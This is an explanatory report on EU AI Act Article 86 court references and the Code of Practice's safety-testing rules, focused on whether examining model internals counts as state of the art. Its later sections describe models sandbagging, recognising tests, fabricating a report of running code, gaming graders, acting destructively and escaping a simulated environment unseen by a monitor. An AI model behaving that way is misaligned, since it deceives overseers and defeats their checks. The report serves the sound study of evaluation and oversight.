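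In November 2024, the court referred 17 questions, which appear in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). It asks whether a customer can learn which algorithm calculates his invoices and what goes into it, and whether a court may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm" from the company. If the answer to the second question is yes, Article 86 would give judges access to a system's internals. Several other questions have little to do with AI, such as whether compensation for ending a contract early may be based on the standard fee when the customer was paying a promotional one.

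The case is poorly suited to interpreting Article 86, which did not yet apply when the court sent its questions. Annex III does not mention telephone bills, and a program that multiplies a tariff by a number of days may not be AI. Such a program would also be easy to explain. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither this reference nor a second one from Sofia could yet succeed under Article 86. No ruling in C-806/24 appears to have followed.

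On 18 December 2025, the CJEU declared another request in the same dispute manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not given enough information, including on why it needed an answer (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The first request could fail for a similar reason.

The second reference that Smith discusses, C-245/25, comes from a lawsuit between two insurers. An expert prepared his report with software that appears to be the program described in MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). That program simulates a road accident from data an expert enters. The Sofia court asks whether the expert must explain the algorithm in full, down to elementary calculations, or whether it is enough that he checked the result against his own experience. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case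 as pending, comments that requiring a full explanation would make commercial software practically unusable in court, while accepting the expert's check would mean that the software licence determines how much anyone can explain.

The CJEU took a middle course on credit scores when it required disclosure of the procedure and principles but not the formula. A result can also be checked without being explained. An expert may be able to confirm from skid marks that a car was travelling at about 60 kilometres an hour without knowing how the program arrived at that figure. But the Court may never reach this question, because Annex III covers AI that assists judicial authorities, and EU Law Radar notes that an expert is not a judicial authority on a literal reading.

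The Sofia court's last question, which could matter more to someone like Ana, is whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before the relevant rules applied and still have effects afterwards. If the retailer rejects her in November 2027 and she writes to it in January 2028, the answer may determine whether it must explain the rejection to her.

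## Safety evaluations under the Code of Practice

Article 86 concerns past decisions about individuals, while Article 55 requires the makers of systemic-risk models to test them for risks such as large-scale cyberattacks. Article 55 does not mention model internals, but the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply, does, mostly as something testers may need to see.

### What Article 55 requires

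The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes Article 55(1) in full. A provider must evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and the evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. According to the Commission's answers on the Code, the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

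Adversarial testing examines a model's behaviour, but the article requires evaluation in general, which could include examining the model's internals. The article also refers to the state of the art, so tests that satisfy it in 2026 may no longer do so in 2028.

The details are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission publishes on its page about the Code. The Georgetown research centre CSET called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects companies to test their most advanced models. The chapter has ten commitments, more specific measures under each, and appendices with most of the technical requirements.

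### From a list of risks to a release

Suppose that the company whose language model runs inside the CV-ranking tool has signed the chapter and wants to release a much stronger model. (The figures that follow are invented.)

The company first identifies the risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. It must also search for others, taking into account a list of possible sources of risk in Appendix 1.3.3, which includes "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency".

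Article 55 does not require providers to make their models more explainable, although it requires them to mitigate systemic risks "including their sources" and the Code of Practice lists a lack of explainability as one source. The same list includes the model's number of users, which providers are not required to reduce. A provider does have to consider whether its limited understanding of the model makes a risk worse. For example, it may not know whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse. It can respond with more testing or stricter limits on use.

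The company then analyses each risk. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours. Its eight example methods include sets of questions, benchmarks, simulations, human uplift studies (which compare what people can do with and without the model) and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to have a flaw in order to study it). None of the eight is an interpretability method, though a company may use one.

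The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, it uses a test of 100 simulated break-ins. It has set its next risk tier at 60, because a model that completes 60 would need stronger safeguards than the company has. The new model completes 41. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, capabilities that testers may not have brought out. The company sets this margin at 10. Adding it to the model's score gives 51, which is below 60, so the company concludes that it can go ahead.

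The company can make this decision from behaviour alone. Risk tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though they may also take into account propensities (what a model tends to do). The safety margin accounts for any uncertainty about how the model works. Examining the model's internals might justify a narrower margin, but the company may also accept a wide one without studying the model further.

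Finally, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. According to the chapter published by the European Commission, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It need only describe the model's architecture at a high level, but the company must keep a detailed description in case the AI Office requests it.

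The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, without redactions except where national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. For its most capable models, it must provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The company publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

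### Testing a model that may be holding back

A model can also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations". Its examples are giving the model more computing time or better tools, changing the prompts, and fine-tuning.

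Suppose the company fine-tunes the new model on 50 break-ins that are not in the test. The model now completes 58 of the 100, and with the margin of 10 it is well above the tier. Either it was holding back before, or it learned something from the 50 examples.

Whether the model held back or learned from the new examples hardly matters for cyber offence. The Code requires testers to match what relevant criminals could get out of the model, so if criminals could fine-tune it in the same way, the score to use is 58. The distinction matters a great deal for loss of control, because a model that held back has misled its makers about what it can do, while learning from new examples is not worrying.

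The company could investigate further without examining internals by fine-tuning another copy on five break-ins instead of 50. If the score still rises to 58, the model probably already had the ability, since five examples can't teach it much. But this would not show whether the model had recognised the test and held back or hadn't understood what the testers wanted. Evidence from activations might help distinguish these explanations, if the methods for reading them are good enough.

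Fine-tuning itself works on model internals, since it uses gradients to change the weights, but nobody needs to know what the weights do.

### What evaluators may see

The chapter's most direct reference to internals is in Appendix 3.4, which requires evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. Logits are the model's raw scores for possible next words. Teams must also have access to the version with the fewest safety measures, which may answer requests that the public version refuses.

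Two words in this sentence have special definitions. "Including" introduces a minimum, whereas the methods in Measure 3.2 are only examples. So if access to activations is appropriate, a signatory cannot offer something else instead. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A team searching for signs of sandbagging inside the model needs its activations, but a team marking the model's answers to 2,000 questions does not.

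The duty to give access therefore depends on the evaluation method. The Code does not require any method that needs access to a model's internals, so in practice the duty covers internals only if someone proposes such a method.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators as well, with access on the same terms. A company doesn't need them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the Code. It also doesn't need them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

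The company chooses the external testers, who need expertise in the risk, experience in evaluation and good information security, but don't need expertise in interpretability. A company that prefers to keep its activations private could therefore hire well-qualified testers who never request them. It may also have good reason to be cautious, because access to activations makes theft easier. The Code requires signatories to consider that danger and secure the evaluation accordingly.

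Evaluators may also have too little time to find a computation in a large model. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, though the time must suit the method and its novelty.

Under the exception for similarly safe models, a company may use a model for comparison only if the company has "sufficient visibility" into that model's characteristics, including its propensities. The Code assumes such visibility for every model the company developed itself. This assumption is reasonable for the architecture, which the company designed, but questionable for propensities, which result from training and which the company may discover only through tests.

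Outside evaluators get less access after the release. Under Measure 3.5, an adequate number of them must have free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the chains of thought of both where these exist. The measure does not mention activations or gradients. The company may provide access through an online interface, which would normally not reveal them, or by publishing the weights, which would make all of the model's internals available.

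### What signatories must do, must allow and may choose

The table sorts the passages in the chapter that relate to model internals and gives one way to comply with each without knowing how the model computes its outputs.

| Provision | What it concerns | A way to comply without that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Must do** | | |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Considering lack of explainability as a source of risk | Record that opacity makes the tests less certain, and widen the safety margin. |
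| Measure 3.2 | State-of-the-art evaluations | Use the best behavioural tests. |
| Appendix 3.2 | Minimising deception during tests | Fine-tune the model, vary the prompts and see whether scores rise. |
| Measure 7.5 | Reporting material changes in the risk landscape, for example a chain of thought that people find harder to read | Have people read 100 chains of thought from the old model and 100 from the new one, and count how many they can follow. |
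| Measure 9.2 | Analysing the root causes of serious incidents | Report the prompts and the safeguard that failed. |
| **Must make possible** | | |
| Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Access to activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate | Hand over the values and leave the interpretation to the evaluators. |
| Measure 3.5 | Outside access to chains of thought after release | Show the evaluators the text. |
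| **May choose** | | |
| Measure 3.2 | Interpretability as an evaluation method | Use other methods. |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring hidden chains of thought, an example that signatories must take into account | Monitor user reports and incidents. |
| Measure 5.1 | Safety measures that make chains of thought more faithful or transparent | Filter the model's inputs and outputs. |

The entry on Appendix 3.2 is the least certain, because it is correct only as long as behavioural techniques are the best available way to reduce deception.

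The chapter mentions chains of thought more often than activations. The Code sometimes treats them as a view of the model's internals, although reading them is not white-box access. Its definition of internal validity, roughly that a test measures what it is supposed to, suggests using reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'". A trace alone doesn't show whether it is representative. One test is to delete a step from the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer never changes, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Comparing the trace with activations would be a more direct check, which the Code neither requires nor rules out.

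Measure 9.2 expressly requires a "root cause analysis" to cover the outputs that led to an incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards, but not the computation that produced the outputs. Suppose that criminals use the new model to shut down a hospital's computers. The company finds that they split the attack into 30 harmless-looking requests, and that its filter checked each request separately. This finding meets the express requirement, although it doesn't explain why the model failed to connect the 30 requests. Signatories need to report only "to the best of their knowledge", and they must record where they lack information.

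The measure also commits signatories to investigating the causes of serious incidents, so a company could not refuse to investigate at all. The first report must reach the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but the root cause isn't required until the final report, which is due up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

### How an unlisted method could become expected

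The Code can come to require more without anyone changing its text, because several duties are tied to the state of the art. The European Commission's text of the chapter distinguishes two standards:

- Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
- The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

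Companies decide among themselves what best practice is, but a method can be state of the art even if they don't use it. According to recital (a) of the chapter, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk.

Suppose researchers build a detector that reads a model's activations to tell when the model is deliberately underperforming. They test it on 20 models trained to do this. Behavioural tests identify 11 of them and the detector identifies 18, with few false alarms on honest models. Signatories could then come under pressure to use the detector.

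1. The researchers publish their results, and two other groups repeat them on large models. The detector now has a good claim to be at the forefront of research, even if no company uses it.
2. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise deception. A company that relies only on prompts and fine-tuning is leaving a risk that it could reduce.
3. The AI Office asks the company about its methods. Under Measure 10.1, the company must keep track of its key decisions on risk assessment and its justifications for relying on particular methods, and must be able to show them.
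4. The AI Office also reads other companies' Model Reports, which describe how they ran their evaluations and what access their testers had. If four competitors use the detector, "it isn't practical" becomes a weak answer.
5. Once providers generally accept the detector, it is best practice too. A company without it then falls short of even the lower standard.

This process also applies to models already on the market. The Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one example of grounds for updating a Model Report, if the improvement gives the company reason to believe that its old justification no longer holds.

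One defence the company could offer is that "state of the art" describes the overall quality of its evaluations, not a checklist of every good method. This argument is strong under Measure 3.2, which sets only a general standard, but weaker under Appendix 3.2, which requires the techniques to minimise the risk of sandbagging. A company that knows of a better way to detect sandbagging and does not use it can hardly claim to be minimising that risk.

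The exception in recital (a) is another defence, but how much it helps depends on the risk. If a model completes only 2 of the 100 break-ins after extensive fine-tuning, a behavioural test may be enough to rule out serious cyber offence. Loss of control is harder to rule out in a very capable model, because a model that behaves well in every test may be safe or may recognise that it is being tested. Behavioural evidence is least likely to be conclusive for risks like this, where examining the model's internals would be most useful.

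A signatory that ignored the detector would find its best defence in Article 55, which refers to "standardised" protocols and tools. A detector that three research groups have tried is not standardised. The European Commission also states that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, so the signatory might break its promise under the Code without breaking the law. This defence would be much weaker once a standards body or the AI Office published a protocol for using such detectors. It also does not cover the separate duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which does not depend on standardised tools.

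The law could therefore require insight into a model's internals, but only if a method for gaining it demonstrably finds something other tests miss. Better general knowledge of how models work would not be enough.

### What the drafts added and dropped

Experts appointed by the AI Office published three drafts of the Code before the final version. The wording on access to model internals became firmer over time, but no version listed interpretability among the evaluation methods.

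The European Commission published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The draft required "best-in-class evaluations" and listed seven of the eight methods in the final text, which added task-based evaluations. It already listed lack of explainability or transparency as a source of risk.

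The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art". A method met the new standard if the majority of AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. The final definition has no such threshold, so an interpretability method could qualify before most researchers accept it, but it is less clear who decides whether it qualifies.

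The second draft also set numerical targets. For the highest risk tier, 80 percent of the evaluations in a Model Report were to use state-of-the-art methods. Larger companies were to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research, which could have included interpretability. The European Commission published its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That draft dropped the targets. The final Code requires open-ended testing but no particular share of research time.

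The second draft committed signatories only to "working towards" grey-box and white-box access for more evaluators, subject to a cost-benefit analysis of security. Grey-box access is partial, for example to logits but not to weights. The final text names activations and gradients and requires access wherever it is appropriate. The final Code also makes outside evaluation before release the normal case. Under the second draft, a company needed it for a risk only if it could not show that the model added nothing to the risk from models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself.

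The Code's final text refers to chains of thought in its measures on collecting evidence, on safety mitigations and on the Model Report. The second draft's commitments on evidence and mitigations do not mention them. Another late change was to add "appropriate" before "model explainability" in the list of risk sources. The word implies that some degree of explainability is enough but does not indicate how much.

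### The chairs' reasons

In the second draft, the chairs explained that they did not prescribe particular safety mitigations because the field had few established solutions "that are known to work", and a fixed set might become outdated or even counterproductive. They preferred an "outcome-based approach", in which companies choose measures in proportion to the risk. The third draft called finding the best methods of understanding models and ensuring their safety "an evolving challenge", and proposed recognising less burdensome alternatives that work equally well.

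These are good reasons for not making interpretability compulsory, but they don't explain why it is missing from the list of example methods in Measure 3.2. Adding it as a ninth example would not have committed anyone to using it, and would have made it easier for an evaluator to argue that access to activations is appropriate. The chairs do not discuss the omission in their notes on the second draft's evidence and mitigation commitments. The law may have contributed, since Article 55 mentions evaluation and adversarial testing but not interpretability. In a statement on the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but did not specify them.

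In the same statement, the chairs recommend regular updates, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. Between updates, they want the AI Office to keep giving guidance on how to comply as new developments arise. This guidance could turn "state of the art" from a term lawyers argue over into a specific expectation, because signatories must interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance. The Commission has promised a review at least every two years, which would make the first one due around July 2027.

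The chairs also doubted that the AI Office had enough people to follow the latest research. If the Office doesn't know about a new method, it will not ask companies why they aren't using it. The chairs supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and recommended a separate team to watch for new technical developments.

### Signatories and everyone else

Twenty-two companies, including xAI, have signed the Safety and Security chapter. It may have no practical effect on many of them, because it applies only to makers of systemic-risk models, and the chairs who wrote it assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such companies worldwide. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

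Signing the Code has some advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, which is more predictable than a dispute over the wording of Article 55 alone. In the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it also treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Signatories can discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which would be a natural place for them to agree on what counts as best practice.

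A company that has not signed the Code may comply by "other appropriate methods", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's format, and Appendix 3.4 does not oblige it to show activations to its evaluators. But it must still assess and mitigate systemic risks and demonstrate that its evaluations reflect the state of the art, because the Act itself requires this. If the makers of comparable models had begun to check for sandbagging with detectors that read activations, the AI Office could ask a non-signatory how it rules out sandbagging without them. The company could not reply that it never agreed to the Code's definitions, because the question would arise under Article 55 of the Act.

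## Whether examining internals belongs to the state of the art

The Code of Practice ties several duties to the state of the art, so what those duties require depends on which tests work. Anthropic, a signatory, already examines internals before it releases its most capable models. But when researchers planted hidden flaws in 56 models and compared tools for finding them, the best behavioural tools found more flaws than the tools that read activations.

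### What Anthropic examines before a release

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, is dated 1 September. It has more than 200 pages, about four of which concern model internals. The card gives a good reason for examining internals: a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions or abilities from behavioural tests. The examination of internals had four steps.

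1. Behavioural monitoring flagged some transcripts as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model.
2. A tool called a natural language autoencoder turned the model's activations at particular words into short descriptions in English.
3. An AI investigator, itself based on Claude, compared these descriptions with what the model had written and done, and looked for mismatches.
4. Claude sorted the mismatches into patterns, and people reviewed them.

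In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the second version "wins decisively". It had no means of running code, so the report could be seen to be false without examining activations. The tool's description of the activations at that point was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This is some evidence that the model was making the report up rather than getting confused, which matters to a company that wants to know whether its model is dishonest.

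Another example better supports examining internals. In a simulated conversation covering many months, a user became heavily dependent on the model. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody had mentioned an evaluation, but the tool described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model briefly considered in its visible reasoning that the scenario might be a test, but only much later. If the tool's description is right, the good behaviour is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real user, and someone reading the transcript would have had little reason to suspect this.

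The same worry, which researchers call evaluation awareness, appears in Anthropic's other system cards from 2026. The table of contents of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview lists a chapter on white-box analysis. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company searched the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed those patterns to see whether its behaviour changed. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it should behave worse once it no longer does.

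To find such patterns, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, which researchers then label. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The labels are the researchers' interpretations, and a feature called "guilt" may have little in common with the feeling.

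In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. According to the technology firm Digital Applied (2026), the same card reports that in coding exercises with a lot of opportunity to game the grading, about 24 percent of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, which the model almost never put into words. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for the next version again has a white-box section.

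This examination is therefore routine, but it is limited. All the activations in the September analysis came from the early version of the model, not the one that Anthropic released. The examination also started from transcripts that had already attracted attention, so it did not look for problems in conversations that seemed harmless. Finally, a trained model produces the English descriptions, and they can be wrong. The transcript confirms the description in the browser game, but very little confirms the one in the conversation with the dependent user.

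### Whether the findings affected the release

Anthropic judged that none of the patterns in the September card indicated a significant concern about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. That gave the company no reason to hold the model back. The card's executive summary, which explains the main risk ratings, doesn't mention the examination of internals.

Behaviour did change a rating. Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and the card attributes this to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Input from outside testers also contributes to launch decisions under the framework that Anthropic uses to comply with the Code.

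The card's treatment of sandbagging is stronger evidence, since Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to minimise deception during tests. Anthropic took 800 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and used a grading model to look for signs that the tested model was holding back. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10. This check, which Anthropic calls lightweight, examines only behaviour, so it would miss a model that held back without leaving any sign in the text. Anthropic has the tools to read activations but relied on transcripts here, so it would be hard to argue that reading activations is already best practice for detecting sandbagging.

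Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any single test contributes to a release decision. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on its main risk categories and then decides by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are mostly good.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misalignment in more detail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates its publication to 14 August. One of its central claims is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim:

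- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the training that these particular models received
- the alignment assessment, which in the system cards includes the work on internals

Findings about internals are therefore part of one of the four arguments. The report also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the behavioural part of the same assessment.

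METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.

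Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not examine the model themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR states that there were no redactions and that its conclusions did not change.

If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, its maker can show this with capability tests and has little need to know its intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this an "inability" argument. It also discusses an alternative, "control", which relies on safeguards that would hold even if the model tried to get round them. Neither argument requires an account of the model's computations.

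But an inability argument weakens as models become more capable. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from those tasks alone. It still thought the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of further information from Anthropic. Once nobody can confidently judge that a model lacks such abilities, a company will need either very good safeguards or evidence about what its model is inclined to do. METR's criticism makes evidence about a model's inclinations more valuable, but does not establish that examining internals can supply it.

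### Practice beyond one company

One company's routine cannot make a method best practice under the Code. The case for calling it best practice would be much stronger if OpenAI and Google also examined internals before each release and relied on the results. Having an interpretability team is not enough to show that they do, since the team's findings may never reach the people who decide on a release.

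*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now prefers work that it can test on current models against a concrete safety goal. The paper draws on Anthropic's research into evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where a simple change to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

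The pragmatic approach is to answer one question about a model, such as whether it recognises a test, with the reliable method that takes the least effort, rather than to understand the whole model. If examining internals becomes state of the art, it will probably take this form, which requires access to internals but only a little mechanistic understanding.

Even at Anthropic, much of the research is at an early stage. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) asks readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments described by a colleague at a lab meeting. One result concerns how to predict which features will change a model's behaviour when researchers adjust them. It would be strange to require every provider to rely on features if specialists are still working that out.

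Outside evaluators also often work without examining internals. METR tested the capabilities of Mythos 5 through an ordinary programming interface, which was enough to find out whether the model could complete a task. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment earlier in the year, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risks from AI agents used inside their own companies. Their participation suggests that the large developers can develop shared practice on misalignment, though agreeing on how to read activations would require much more than taking part in an outside assessment.

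### Experiments with planted flaws

In early 2024, before most of the evidence existed, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send prompts will miss too much. They wrote that white-box access allows stronger attacks, fine-tuning and closer interpretation of the model. They also wanted auditors to see training data, code and documentation. Later experiments have supported their claims about data and fine-tuning better than their claim about interpretation.

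The best-known experiment is a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. One group trained a language model to exploit known errors in the program that scores answers during training. For example, if the scoring program wrongly favours recipes containing chocolate, the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong. The group also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who didn't know what was wrong with the model, then tried to find out.

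All three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. Because the fourth team lacked both, and the experiment covered only one model and four teams, it can't separate the benefit of white-box access from the benefit of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that success depended heavily on samples of the training data. Some teams did use interpretability, but searching the training documents can expose a hidden objective without reading activations.

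Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested more methods on many more models. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

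| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with many varied openings written by a second model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model under test, also with varied openings | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Set beginnings for the model's answers, also varied | Behavioural | 51.6% |
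| Summaries from a separate automated audit | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The investigator did worse with the last tool than with no tool. Other white-box tools did better on some models. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessions. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from examples. Sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, helped little on any type of model.

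Internals may still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues that the investigator failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't distinguish the clue from noise, or didn't turn it into a guess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was no longer near the frontier by late 2026, and a stronger model or a human specialist might get more from the same activations. Llama 3.3 is also much less capable than the models that worry regulators, and a planted flaw may look different inside a model from one that develops in ordinary training.

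The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had something to find. Suppose that 2 of 100 new models have a hidden flaw, and that a method flags 90 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of sound ones. It will flag about 2 flawed models and 10 sound ones, so about five of every six alarms will be false. Such a method would be useful for deciding where to investigate further, but far too unreliable to be the sole ground for blocking a release.

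The most successful tool works without activations but requires an interface that accepts plain text outside the usual chat format, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't offer. On this evidence, an evaluator looking for hidden behaviour should ask for that interface before asking for activations.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested sandbagging detection more directly in 2025. According to its list of publications, it ran an auditing game to compare ten detection methods. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those that did but could not do so reliably. Methods based on internals looked more promising than behavioural ones at first, but they did not solve the problem. Further training worked best at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct example was enough. However, it sometimes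 also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

This supports the Code's choice of fine-tuning as an example in Appendix 3.2, but a company still has no dependable way to tell whether its model was deceiving it.

### Chains of thought as weaker evidence

For several years, developers have had an easier way to look for bad intentions, which is to read the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several organisations, called this a promising but imperfect opportunity, warned that it might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

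The warning has held up. On 2 December 2026, the UK institute published results from its tests of new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives some of the numbers:

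- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes.
- When told to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than older ones, though they still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
- When told to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so without alerting a monitor in 45 percent of the attempts it made. For earlier models, the figure was below 15 percent. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning.

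The third figure leaves out the cases in which the model refused, which were 64 percent of its runs. If refusals were equally common in that environment, the model escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The institute tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. The results on leaving content out were obtained with explicit instructions to do so, and they do not show how often a model does this in normal use.

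The first figure is probably the most important for the Code. A monitor can read only what a model writes, and a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing may also be able to plan something harmful that way. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

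Chains of thought are still worth reading. In one test, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The model succeeded in about 25 percent of attempts when the monitor could not see its reasoning and in 16 to 17 percent when the monitor could. But it wrote very little reasoning in this test, even at the highest effort setting, and its success hardly depended on whether it wrote any. Anthropic regards such results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) describes the wider pattern as a seesaw, in which models are perhaps becoming safer but also harder to monitor.

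AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, which suggests that evaluators cannot simply switch to reading activations. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. The institute had already warned in May, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, that audits before release, monitoring in use and investigations after incidents could all become less reliable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate kinds of oversight, so one could weaken without the others weakening.

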